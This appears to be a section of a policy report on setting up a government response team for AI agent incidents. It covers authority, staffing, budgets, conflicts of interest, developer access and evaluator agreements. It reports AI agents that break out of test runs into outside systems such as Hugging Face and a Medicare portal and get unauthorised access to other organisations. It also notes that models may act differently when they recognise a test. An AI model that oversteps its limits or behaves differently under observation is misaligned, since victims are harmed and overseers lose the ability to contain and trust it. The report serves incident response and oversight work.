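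### Britain and the European Union

Britain announced its plan on 12 October 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the government's digital and culture department (DCMS) would together "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. They complement each other well because the NCSC handles serious cyber incidents, AISI tests frontier models, and a department can take legislation through parliament. Muncaster reports that many details were still unsettled. For a response team, the most important of these is which body leads when the three disagree.

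Narayan also promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed". Depending on the wording, that could mean anything from an internal memo to a British version of the NTSB. The plan also depends on US cooperation. The Trump administration had earlier blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States, and AISI had only just resumed testing frontier models. A British team would be in a weak position if it needed an American company's model during an emergency and the US government refused access.

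The European Union has the strongest legal powers of any authority described here. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). When these powers took effect, the unit that uses them had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

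The first uses of those powers were slow by the standards of an emergency. OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face attack in the second half of July. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to any provider on 24 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office had found both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Office wanted to know more about the Hugging Face attack and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The requests for information are the only step the Commission has described, although Fischer and Presta call this an investigation.

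Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. If the Act does not, the AI Office could fine a company over a product on sale but might have no authority over the internal runs in which the 2026 incidents began. For now, the Office is suited to the weeks after containment, when investigators need someone who can compel a reluctant company to answer.

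### RAND's recommendations for loss of control

None of these bodies was designed for an AI system that its developer cannot stop. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, addressed that case a year before the Hugging Face attack. It defines loss of control as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

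They found problems at each stage. Governments and developers had no shared list of warning signs, and detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. Companies' safety frameworks differed on when to escalate, and nobody had set a clear threshold for an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection might not be enough to contain an AI system, and containment could fail altogether if the system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

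Their recommendations follow the same order. For detection, governments and developers should agree on a definition and a set of criteria, improve the benchmarks and share information, including where large amounts of computing power are. Knowing this would be valuable to a response team because, if an agent copied itself to rented servers, the team would need to know quickly who owned them.

For escalation, developers should write protocols and rehearse them regularly, while governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm. An engineer who sees executives failing to report an incident could then call the response team directly. For containment, developers should prepare fast, flexible measures, and governments should help protect model weights from theft. Somani and colleagues also call for more research on containment, which implies that some of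 the necessary tools do not exist yet.

The case for settling command in advance is that the longer officials spend deciding who has authority, the more servers, money or credentials the AI system may acquire, and the harder it becomes to contain.

### Who gives the orders

American cyber response has a command structure that an AI team could adapt. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, divides the work into four "lines of effort". CISA helps victims protect their systems, the FBI and the Justice Department pursue the attacker, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence, and the affected organisation runs its own recovery. For a significant incident, the lead agencies meet in a Unified Coordination Group, and a White House body called the Cyber Response Group resolves issues that the agencies cannot.

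The plan fits control incidents badly in one respect, because the federal government normally leaves an affected private company to manage its own response. That makes sense when the company is a victim, but in the Hugging Face attack the agents belonged to OpenAI, which also held most of the evidence and the means of stopping them. An AI version of the plan needs a fifth line of effort for the source of the incident, with someone outside the company responsible for checking that the agents have stopped.

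The following division of authority would fill that gap.

| Decision | Who makes it | If that person refuses or cannot be reached |
|---|---|---|
| End an agent's runs and revoke its credentials | The developer's on-call engineer, without asking an executive | The response team's leader asks a named government official for an order |
| Withdraw a model from all customers | The developer's chief executive | The same official orders it, and a court reviews the order within days |
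| Tell the victim | The developer makes the first call | The response team calls the victim itself |
| Settle a dispute between agencies | The response team's leader | The White House or its equivalent decides; containment continues in the meantime |

The more damage a shutdown could do, the more authority it should require. Ending one test run might waste a few thousand dollars of computing, so a junior engineer should be able to do it on suspicion. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks rely on could itself hurt people, which justifies having someone more senior decide and a court review the decision. Any order to shut down a model, and any refusal, should go on record, since investigators will later ask why the model kept running.

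A government order of this kind needs legal authority, which the Super Intelligence Force lacks. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that legislatures establish this authority in advance and apply it in steps, from demands for information up to limits on computing power. Microsoft also wants the riskiest systems to have an externally controlled "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity. A brake outside the model's reach is a good idea, but an attacker who gained control of it could shut down a hospital's software, so using it should require two people from different organisations. No brake would work on open-weight copies that people run on their own machines.

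The developer should make the first call to a victim because it knows which flaw its agent used. But the victim should not hear only from the developer, which also has to consider the risk of a lawsuit. A liaison from the response team should join the call or follow it within hours, confirm that the message has reached someone who can fix the flaw, and remain the victim's contact until the incident is over. When an outside lab is running the test, as in the Gemini case, whoever detects the intrusion should make the call, and the lab and the developer should agree to this in their contract before testing begins.

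Agencies are most likely to clash before they know whether a human attacker is involved. Suppose an AI agent is inside a hospital's network. FBI officers who suspect that a criminal is directing it may want the connection left open so that they can trace him. CISA's staff, who are helping the hospital, want it closed. The default should be to cut the connection while the agencies argue, because responders can copy logs and memory first but cannot undo harm to a patient. The FBI should have to persuade the White House group that waiting is worth the risk.

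### Testing the arrangement

Exercises test whether these arrangements work before an emergency. CISA runs Cyber Storm, a national exercise in which agencies and companies respond to a simulated attack. The ninth, in 2024, concerned attacks on data in the cloud, with food and agriculture as the main affected sector. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) draws findings from observation, participants' feedback and the process of designing the exercise. Designing an exercise is an easy way to find mistakes. For example, a planner may discover that nobody has the telephone number of a developer's on-call engineer.

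A useful AI exercise would start on a Friday night with a report from a victim, because developers have often been slow to detect incidents. The organisers would then add one difficulty at a time: the on-call engineer wants permission from an executive who is on a plane, two agencies give conflicting instructions, and a journalist calls the hospital before the developer does. The organisers should time how long it takes to stop the agent, to reach someone at the hospital who can act, and to settle the agencies' dispute. They should also have the team shut down a harmless agent running on the developer's machines, because only talking through the steps cannot show whether the shutdown procedure works.

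### Incidents that cross borders

The Medicare breach involved an American company and an Australian victim. The two countries have long shared intelligence, yet the warning went to a public inbox. Microsoft proposes four remedies for severe incidents: compatible categories and report forms, a national point of contact in each country, secure channels for notification and response, and joint exercises. The points of contact would be the cheapest to set up and would have helped most in the Medicare case.

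Few countries are close to having all four. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. At most seven (fewer than 30 per cent) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Cross-border information exchange and exercises were among the most evident gaps. The assessment would miss any confidential channels, so the true position may be somewhat better.

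*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that Washington had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might reasonably suspect the US government. A quick message explaining that nobody had ordered the attack could stop them from retaliating.

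Such a message has to reach someone who can act on it. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, even though the two militaries had arrangements for talking in a crisis. A link between technical teams that also exchange routine reports might survive a political quarrel better than one between ministers.

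China has the institutions to respond to AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260, a government standards committee, issued response guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. TC260 has also worked on AI safety with CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, which would be the natural counterpart to CISA.

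Zhang and colleagues nevertheless consider China's preparedness for catastrophic risks underdeveloped, because existing Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security. They recommend that developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect once a model becomes dangerously capable. These commitments would help prevent emergencies, but they would not cover how CNCERT should respond if an American AI agent were found in a hospital's computer systems.

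Severity numbers could cause confusion, because Chinese emergency plans usually call the most serious events Level I, while in the American cyber scheme a higher number means a worse incident. A shared form should therefore state in words which systems the agent entered, which flaw it used, whether it has stopped, and whom to call. The American side would also have to send evidence that its Chinese counterparts could check, because a government caught deliberately hacking a hospital could also blame a runaway agent.

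## Staffing the team

A response team needs both the authority to act and people who know how to use it. The table shows what eight roles involve on the first day of an incident like the Medicare breach, when an agent has entered someone else's system and may still be running.

| Role | Work on the first day | Permanent or on call |
|---|---|---|
| Incident lead | Sets priorities, records decisions, and asks officials for an order if the developer refuses to act | Permanent |
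| Model-behaviour researcher | Reads transcripts to establish what the agent was doing, whether anyone told it to, and what it might try next | Permanent |
| Large-scale systems engineer | Works with the developer's staff to find and stop every running copy of the agent | Permanent |
| Digital forensics specialist | Copies logs, memory and disks, and documents who has handled them | Permanent |
| Security specialist | Identifies the flaw the agent used and any passwords it took, and helps the victim close the hole | Permanent |
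| Liaison | Telephones the victim, remains its contact, and tells the public what the team has confirmed | Permanent |
| Domain expert | Judges the danger, such as whether a model's instructions for altering a virus would work | On call |
| Lawyer | Advises on what the team may copy and whom it must notify, and drafts formal demands for evidence | On call |

The systems engineer may be the hardest team member to find outside the AI developers. A large developer can run agents on thousands of machines, under scheduling software that restarts any job that fails. Someone who kills an agent's process may find it running again a minute later on another machine. An engineer who has operated such a system knows to stop the scheduler first, and to suspend the automatic clean-up that deletes old logs.

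Six roles are permanent because every serious incident needs them and people work faster with colleagues they have practised with. Domain experts can be on call because nobody knows whether the next incident will concern a virus, a power grid or a bank. A lawyer can also be on call, as long as the team already has its standard access agreements and evidence forms. Drafting those while an agent is running would waste much of the first day.

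### Covering nights and weekends

A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee covers about 32 of them on average after leave and training. Filling one seat at all hours therefore takes 168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 people. Filling all eight seats would take 42 people, and those on shift would have nothing to do on most nights.

It would be cheaper to employ two people in each permanent role, 12 in total. In an ordinary week they work a combined 384 hours. A duty desk with someone always awake uses 168 of those, which leaves 216 for exercises, building tools and handling incidents. When a serious incident begins, each pair splits the day into two 12-hour shifts, and the liaison on shift also answers the duty telephone. After about three days the staff will be too tired to work safely, so reservists have to start relieving them. The team could not take on a second serious incident at the same time without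 outside help.

The duty desk also lowers the earlier estimate of 22 call-outs a year to 17, and that assumes the team does nothing else. Each call-out takes 640 hours, and the team's 216 spare hours a week add up to about 11,200 a year. Six call-outs a year would take about a third of that time and leave a reasonable amount for preparation. A host that already runs a night desk for cyber incidents could save the equivalent of five people by having that desk answer the telephone, but the desk's staff would need to know whom to wake.

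### What the team would cost

The budget below adds a reserve of 40 people to the permanent 12. Reservists keep their ordinary jobs, train with the team for ten days a year and join it when called. The figures are assumptions for a team in the United States, although the clearance cost is based on what the government pays for a new top-secret clearance, which is more than $5,000.

| Item | Assumption | Cost in the first year |
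|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 12 people at $300,000 each ($220,000 in pay, $80,000 for benefits, taxes and office space) | $3.60 million |
| Retainers for the reserve | 40 people at $10,000 each | $0.40 million |
| Reserve training | 40 people for 10 days at $2,000 a day | $0.80 million |
| Reserve call-outs | 6 call-outs, each using 5 reservists for 10 days at $2,000 a day | $0.60 million |
| Travel | 6 call-outs, 8 travellers each, $5,000 a person | $0.24 million |
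| Exercises | 2 at $150,000 each | $0.30 million |
| Computing, software and secure equipment | A fixed allowance | $1.50 million |
| Security clearances | 12 permanent staff and 20 reservists at $6,000 each, first year only | $0.19 million |
| **Total** | | **$7.63 million** |

Later years would cost about $7.4 million, plus clearances for replacements. The 40 reservists cost half as much as the 12 permanent staff, which is the main argument for having a reserve.

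The assumption about pay is the least certain, because the best-known researchers at the leading developers earn millions of dollars a year. If the two model-behaviour researchers and the two systems engineers cost $1 million each, the total would rise to about $10.4 million.

### What the US government has now

The US government's obvious source of such people is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The response team costed above would take three-quarters of CAISSI's budget but only about a tenth of the British unit's.

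The American centre had just over 20 staff in 2025, with expertise in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Moving 12 of them to a response team would leave too few to test models.

Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

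By November, the White House arrangement was operating informally, according to two former officials cited by ABC News. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while supporters hope for more influence and perhaps more money. A response team close to the White House could get an emergency order more easily. But the centre has stopped publishing its test results, and a response team that did the same could not reassure anyone that an incident was over. The turnover also won't help with recruitment.

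Congress could make the centre more stable. In June a House panel advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, so the centre would still need an appropriation.

Egan, Michaels and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the government in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the lead agency for AI risks and fund it well enough to do the job. They considered the AI Action Plan a good foundation but "a high-level blueprint" that left open questions about implementation and legal authority. They also wrote that technical expertise remained concentrated in a handful of companies, which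 had neither the national security knowledge nor the commercial incentive to manage the risks to the country.

Egan and colleagues wanted AI companies to help revise CISA's incident response playbooks and to have seats in the planned AI information-sharing centre. They also recommended a permanent mechanism for reviewing incidents, and regular tabletop exercises (discussions of an imagined emergency) with companies and nonprofits. The exercises would help with staffing because officials would learn before an emergency which outside engineers to call.

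### Hiring outsiders in a hurry

Most people with the right skills work outside government. Even the faster routes into US federal service usually take three to six months, so an agency that starts recruiting on the day of an incident will probably get its experts after the incident is over. The most useful routes are listed below.

| Route | Whom it can bring in | How long it takes | Main limits |
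|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres who have been there at least 90 days | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Excludes company employees; the lender can end the loan at any time |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone with the expertise, including company employees | Potentially quick, but internal reviews can cause delays | Cannot do regular employees' work or cover staff shortages; pay capped at about $163,000 a year in 2025 |
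| Schedule A appointment for a "critical hiring need" | Anyone suitable | Usually weeks or months, conceivably days | Lasts 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 days |
| Order under a standing contract | The contractor's employees | Weeks to two months, once the contract exists | Setting up the contract takes several months or more; contractors cannot direct federal staff |

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university can keep paying a professor who is on loan to the government, so the government may get the professor's help for free. Experts and consultants can waive government pay and keep their usual salaries. However, they are barred from doing regular employees' work, and CAISSI already employs people to test models, so a lawyer there might reasonably conclude that the centre could not appoint an outside model tester this way.

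Schedule A is a group of exceptions to competitive hiring. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, can add one for AI emergencies without an act of Congress. Other exceptions already cover university faculty, for up to 130 working days a year, and exchanges with industry. Opening the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies would require legislation.

Getting a security clearance can take longer than hiring. A secret clearance usually takes several months. A top-secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Even someone with a clearance may wait weeks or months for a second agency to accept it. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies attach so many restrictions that the holder can do little useful work. Agencies also treat past drug use differently, as some tolerate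 almost none while others overlook use from several years ago.

A response team should not require clearances for every job, because people who are not US citizens cannot hold one, and they earned 59 per cent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. In the Medicare case, the important records were a company's transcripts and a victim's server logs, and reading those doesn't inherently require access to state secrets. This is why the budget above covers clearances for only half the reservists.

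Agencies also struggle to assess candidates. Recruiters who know little about AI may rely on advanced degrees, which some good researchers lack. New arrivals need a building pass, a computer and accounts, which normally take a few weeks. A crisis also gives employers a reason to keep their experts. A university that agreed beforehand to lend a security researcher may want her to stay if its own network is under attack.

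The most complete remedy is a national AI reserve corps, which would hire people, get them security clearances and train them before an emergency. Its members would keep their ordinary jobs and have job protection like military reservists'. The 40-person reserve is a small version of the same idea. Standing contracts with response clauses could supply more people, and Congress could create a special hiring authority for AI emergencies. Agencies could also speed up clearances, adopt consistent rules on past drug use and hire recruiters who understand AI.

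None of these would help much if each agency competed for the same few researchers during a crisis. Agencies could improve staffing most quickly by listing the AI specialists they already employ, with their skills and clearances. Making this list requires no new law, and it would show which skills the reserve lacks.

### Investigators with a stake in the result

Most of the people who best understand a developer's systems work for that developer or a rival, or own shares in one of them. An investigator with $2 million of stock in the developer has a reason to find the incident minor, while a rival's engineer has a reason to find it serious and might learn trade secrets during the investigation.

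US law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. Stock can create a conflict as soon as a company grants it, even if the employee can't sell it yet. Agencies can designate short-term staff as "special government employees", who may work up to 130 days a year and keep their company salaries. But the criminal ban still applies to them, so an OpenAI engineer serving this way generally could not investigate OpenAI without a waiver. Most of these rules on individuals do not apply to contractors' staff, although the contractor itself may have a conflict of interest.

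Recusal, in which people with a conflict of interest step aside, can work if the reserve is big enough. Suppose that 24 of the 40 reservists work for the three largest developers, eight at each. If an incident happened at one of them, its eight employees would step aside, leaving 32 reservists. Excluding the two rivals' employees as well would leave only 16, who would have to supply the lawyer, the domain experts and all the relief shifts. Rivals' engineers could still help with tasks such as shutting down servers at a cloud company, provided they don't see the developer's secrets or help decide what caused the incident. All reservists should declare their employers and shareholdings every year so that the duty officer can rule people out in minutes.

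Secondment, in which a company lends an employee for a year or two, brings in up-to-date knowledge. But an employee who expects to return may hesitate to write a harsh report about the company. Banning returns would deter most people from joining. A narrower rule could let them return but bar them from working for the company on any incident they investigated while on secondment.

Higher pay would address the conflict more directly, because permanent staff could afford to sell their shares and stay. An extra $2.8 million for four specialists would be well spent if it kept people with a financial interest in the developer out of the most important jobs, even though it is a large sum compared with ordinary government salaries. It would not remove every conflict, since few other employers need these skills and staff may want to work for a developer later.

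Some of the expertise already exists outside the companies. Three people from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. But nonprofits can have a different conflict of interest if their research depends on developers continuing to give them access. The strictest rules should apply to the incident lead and the model-behaviour researchers, because they judge what the evidence means.

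### Protecting responders from what they read

Some misuse incidents involve sexual images of children, instructions for torture, or a teenager's last conversations before suicide. The main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis recognises repeated exposure to such material at work as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health.

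The team can reduce the risk by viewing images small, blurred and in black and white, keeping the sound off unless someone needs it, and limiting how long each person does this work each day. Staff should be able to refuse an assignment without explaining why, and to see a counsellor who does not report to their manager. Reservists need a follow-up call some weeks later, because they return to workplaces where nobody knows what they saw.

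Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in the United States, with no general exemption for researchers. Before the team encounters any, it therefore needs an agreement with the police on who may handle them. The team should similarly restrict access to dangerous biological instructions, which often only the biologist assessing them needs to read in full.

### Using AI models to stretch a small staff

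OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of agent runs, far more than people could read. Reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, the permanent staff of 12 would need more than six years to get through even a million transcripts of 2,000 words each. If an AI model flagged one transcript in a thousand as suspicious, six people could read the flagged ones in about three days.

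The team would then need to know how many bad transcripts the model had missed. If the staff read 300 random unflagged transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the unflagged transcripts are bad. Among a million transcripts, that could still leave nearly 10,000 bad ones. The staff could also test the model by hiding 100 transcripts of known misconduct among the rest. If the model finds 80, it probably misses about a fifth of similar cases, though it may do much worse on kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to include.

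A transcript may contain a prompt injection, so the model reading it should have no internet access and no way to change the evidence. It should preferably come from a different developer than the model under investigation, since related models may have the same blind spots. Running an open-weight model on the team's own machines would avoid sending one company's transcripts to another.

AI models can also draft timelines, translate messages and write software to search logs. People should still call victims and decide what to shut down. Anyone who will have to defend a finding in court should read the transcripts it is based on, because an AI-written summary can leave out an important line.

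## What access the team needs from developers

Most of the evidence about a control incident is on the developer's machines, so a response team can find out only as much as the developer lets it see and run. The table lists seven tiers of access, starting with the one that exposes the least. Activations, in the sixth row, are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input, so unlike the weights, they change with each input.

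| Access tier | Question it answers | What it cannot answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Does the released model still misbehave if someone repeats the task? | What happened in the incident, or how an internal version behaves | Small, since customers can already do this |
| Querying it without safeguards | Has the model itself improved after a repair, or does a filter hide the problem? | What instructions the agent had at the time | Anyone who steals the login gets unfiltered help with hacking or weapons |
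| Complete transcripts and system logs | What did the agent do, in what order, and did anyone direct it to? | Why training produced the tendency, and anything the system did not record | Exposure of users' conversations, passwords, and raw reasoning that a rival could train on |
| The original test environment | Does the behaviour recur under the same conditions, and which change stops it? | Where the tendency came from | The agent could escape again, and the setup reveals weak points in the developer's network |
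| Staff interviews | What did the engineers intend and notice, and where are the other records? | Why the model acted as it did, which staff can only infer | Staff may reveal unrelated secrets or fear for their jobs |
| Weights and internal activations | Did the model register that the action broke a rule, or that it was in a test? | Whether that signal caused the action, without further experiments | A thief who copies the weights has the model permanently |
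| Training data and the means to retrain | Did training reward this behaviour, and does it go away without that training? | What happened on the day | Exposure of the developer's most valuable methods and of personal data |

Anyone can investigate the false tip to the Philadelphia police by showing Claude Haiku 4.5 a copy of the police page and seeing whether it invents another sighting. The transcript would show whether the model treated the form as an exercise or as something a real detective might read. In the original environment, investigators could add a ban on submitting forms and count how many tips still went out. They would need the training records to learn whether training had rewarded the model for making up personal details.

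Investigators would have learned even less about the Medicare breach by querying the public model, because the agent was internal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about the Hugging Face attack, which arose long before anyone would have tested a finished model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that many risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

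A team can work through the tiers out of order. On the first day it needs transcripts, logs and someone who can explain them, while training data can wait. It can reduce most of the risks in the last column by examining the evidence on the developer's machines instead of taking copies.

### What a root-cause investigation needs

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR, which evaluates advanced models, published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents. METR wanted investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning changed as the incident went on. They should also ask whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR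 urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access this would take:

1. Running every model involved, and trying to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. One transcript cannot show how often a model does something. If it misbehaves in one run out of 200, an investigator who repeats the task 100 times has a 61 per cent chance of seeing nothing. It takes about 600 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour once.
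2. Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident. A developer that picks out the relevant transcripts has already decided what the incident consisted of. When agents work together, one agent's transcript may make sense only beside another's.
3. Interviews with staff, who know what a test was for, what an odd label in a log means and which records nobody has mentioned.
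4. Running classifiers over the training data. Here an investigator gives an AI model a plain-language question, such as "Did the agent get around a restriction?", and has it label each training example. The count shows whether similar behaviour was common in training, and investigators can check whether it earned a reward.
5. For the most thorough investigations, ablation tests. The developer removes part of the training data, trains again and compares the two models. A classifier can find a suspicious pattern in the data, but only an experiment like this can show that the pattern caused the behaviour.

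The first item also protects developers from unfair conclusions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model has bad aims, and that researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The model that filed real visa applications might have mistaken the live website for another practice copy. Investigators could test this by labelling the live site clearly and running the task again.

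Because a full investigation takes a long time, METR suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts. Ablation would be the hardest item to obtain because retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive. Repeating only the last stage of training, or using a smaller model, would cost less but give weaker evidence. The other requests are more ordinary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR use their most capable internal models and read those models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Nothing on the list requires a copy of the weights to leave the developer's building.

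### The agreements of October and November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now both give embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators, standing access inside the company. Anthropic did so first. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of models).

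| Agreement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people assessing risks, incidents and safety practices | Company laptops, desks and internal tools, much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in preset categories |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months, asking whether models try to subvert their controls and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
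| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful attempts) | Copies of the model saved during the run, with transcripts and monitoring records | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with raw reasoning and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about internal-only models |
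| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The models' inner workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR gets more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators, and Anthropic's staff are encouraged to talk to METR's people as they would to colleagues. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"*, quotes the company's examples of what Anthropic can redact: customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. However, EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what falls within these categories.

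OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles from September include time to fix problems before the findings are published. A delay is reasonable for an unpatched flaw, but one with no fixed end would work much like a veto.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the promise unmet, and thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects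 that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Some of OpenAI's terms would cause trouble in an incident. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with something awkward to report would probably keep quiet. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Some check is sensible because employees can be wrong, but this one lets the company keep true statements out of a report. Apollo can at least say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards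 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential.

The worst of the three is Transluce's agreement not to publish results about internal-only models. Internal models broke into both the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, so a response team under the same restriction could have told the public very little about either break-in. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps with oversight inside OpenAI but doesn't help victims.

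Redactions can also remove a lot under the more generous terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where experts might disagree. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and response teams should publish a similar one.

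A company can end voluntary access whenever it wants. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies by law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Placing four evaluators at each of five developers would also take 20 people, about as many as worked at the government's whole AI testing centre in 2025. Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

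### Clauses to sign before an incident

Most of these agreements are for planned studies with a fixed subject. A response team needs a contract that is already signed and takes effect when an incident occurs, because a developer in a crisis has strong reasons to negotiate slowly. The draft below uses the severity levels defined earlier, in which Level 3 covers an agent that has broken into someone else's system.

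| Subject | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| First access | Within 4 hours of a Level 3 or 4 call-out, the developer gives the team the transcripts and logs it has found and the telephone number of an engineer who can stop the agent. Within 24 hours the team can run every model involved, and within 72 hours it can use the original test environment. Training records follow within ten working days of a request. |
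| Records | The developer keeps transcripts and network logs from its own tests, training and internal use for 12 months. Within an hour of detecting an incident, it suspends deletion. It keeps the models, environments and training records involved until the investigators release them. |
| Scope | The team chooses the questions, dates and models. If the developer objects, an arbitrator whom both sides chose in advance rules within 48 hours. Access already granted continues in the meantime. |
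| Payment | The developer pays a fixed annual fee into a common fund, whether or not it has an incident. It supplies computing and workspace free of charge. |
| Redaction | The developer can redact customers' personal data, legal advice, technical details that would help a rival build a model, and details that would help someone repeat the attack. It cannot redact what the agent did to outsiders, when the developer found out or which safeguards failed. The team marks every redaction with its category, and the arbitrator settles disputes. |
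| Publication | The team publishes the basic facts within 30 days and needs nobody's approval. The developer sees each report five working days in advance. The team can hold back details of an unfixed flaw for up to 90 days. |
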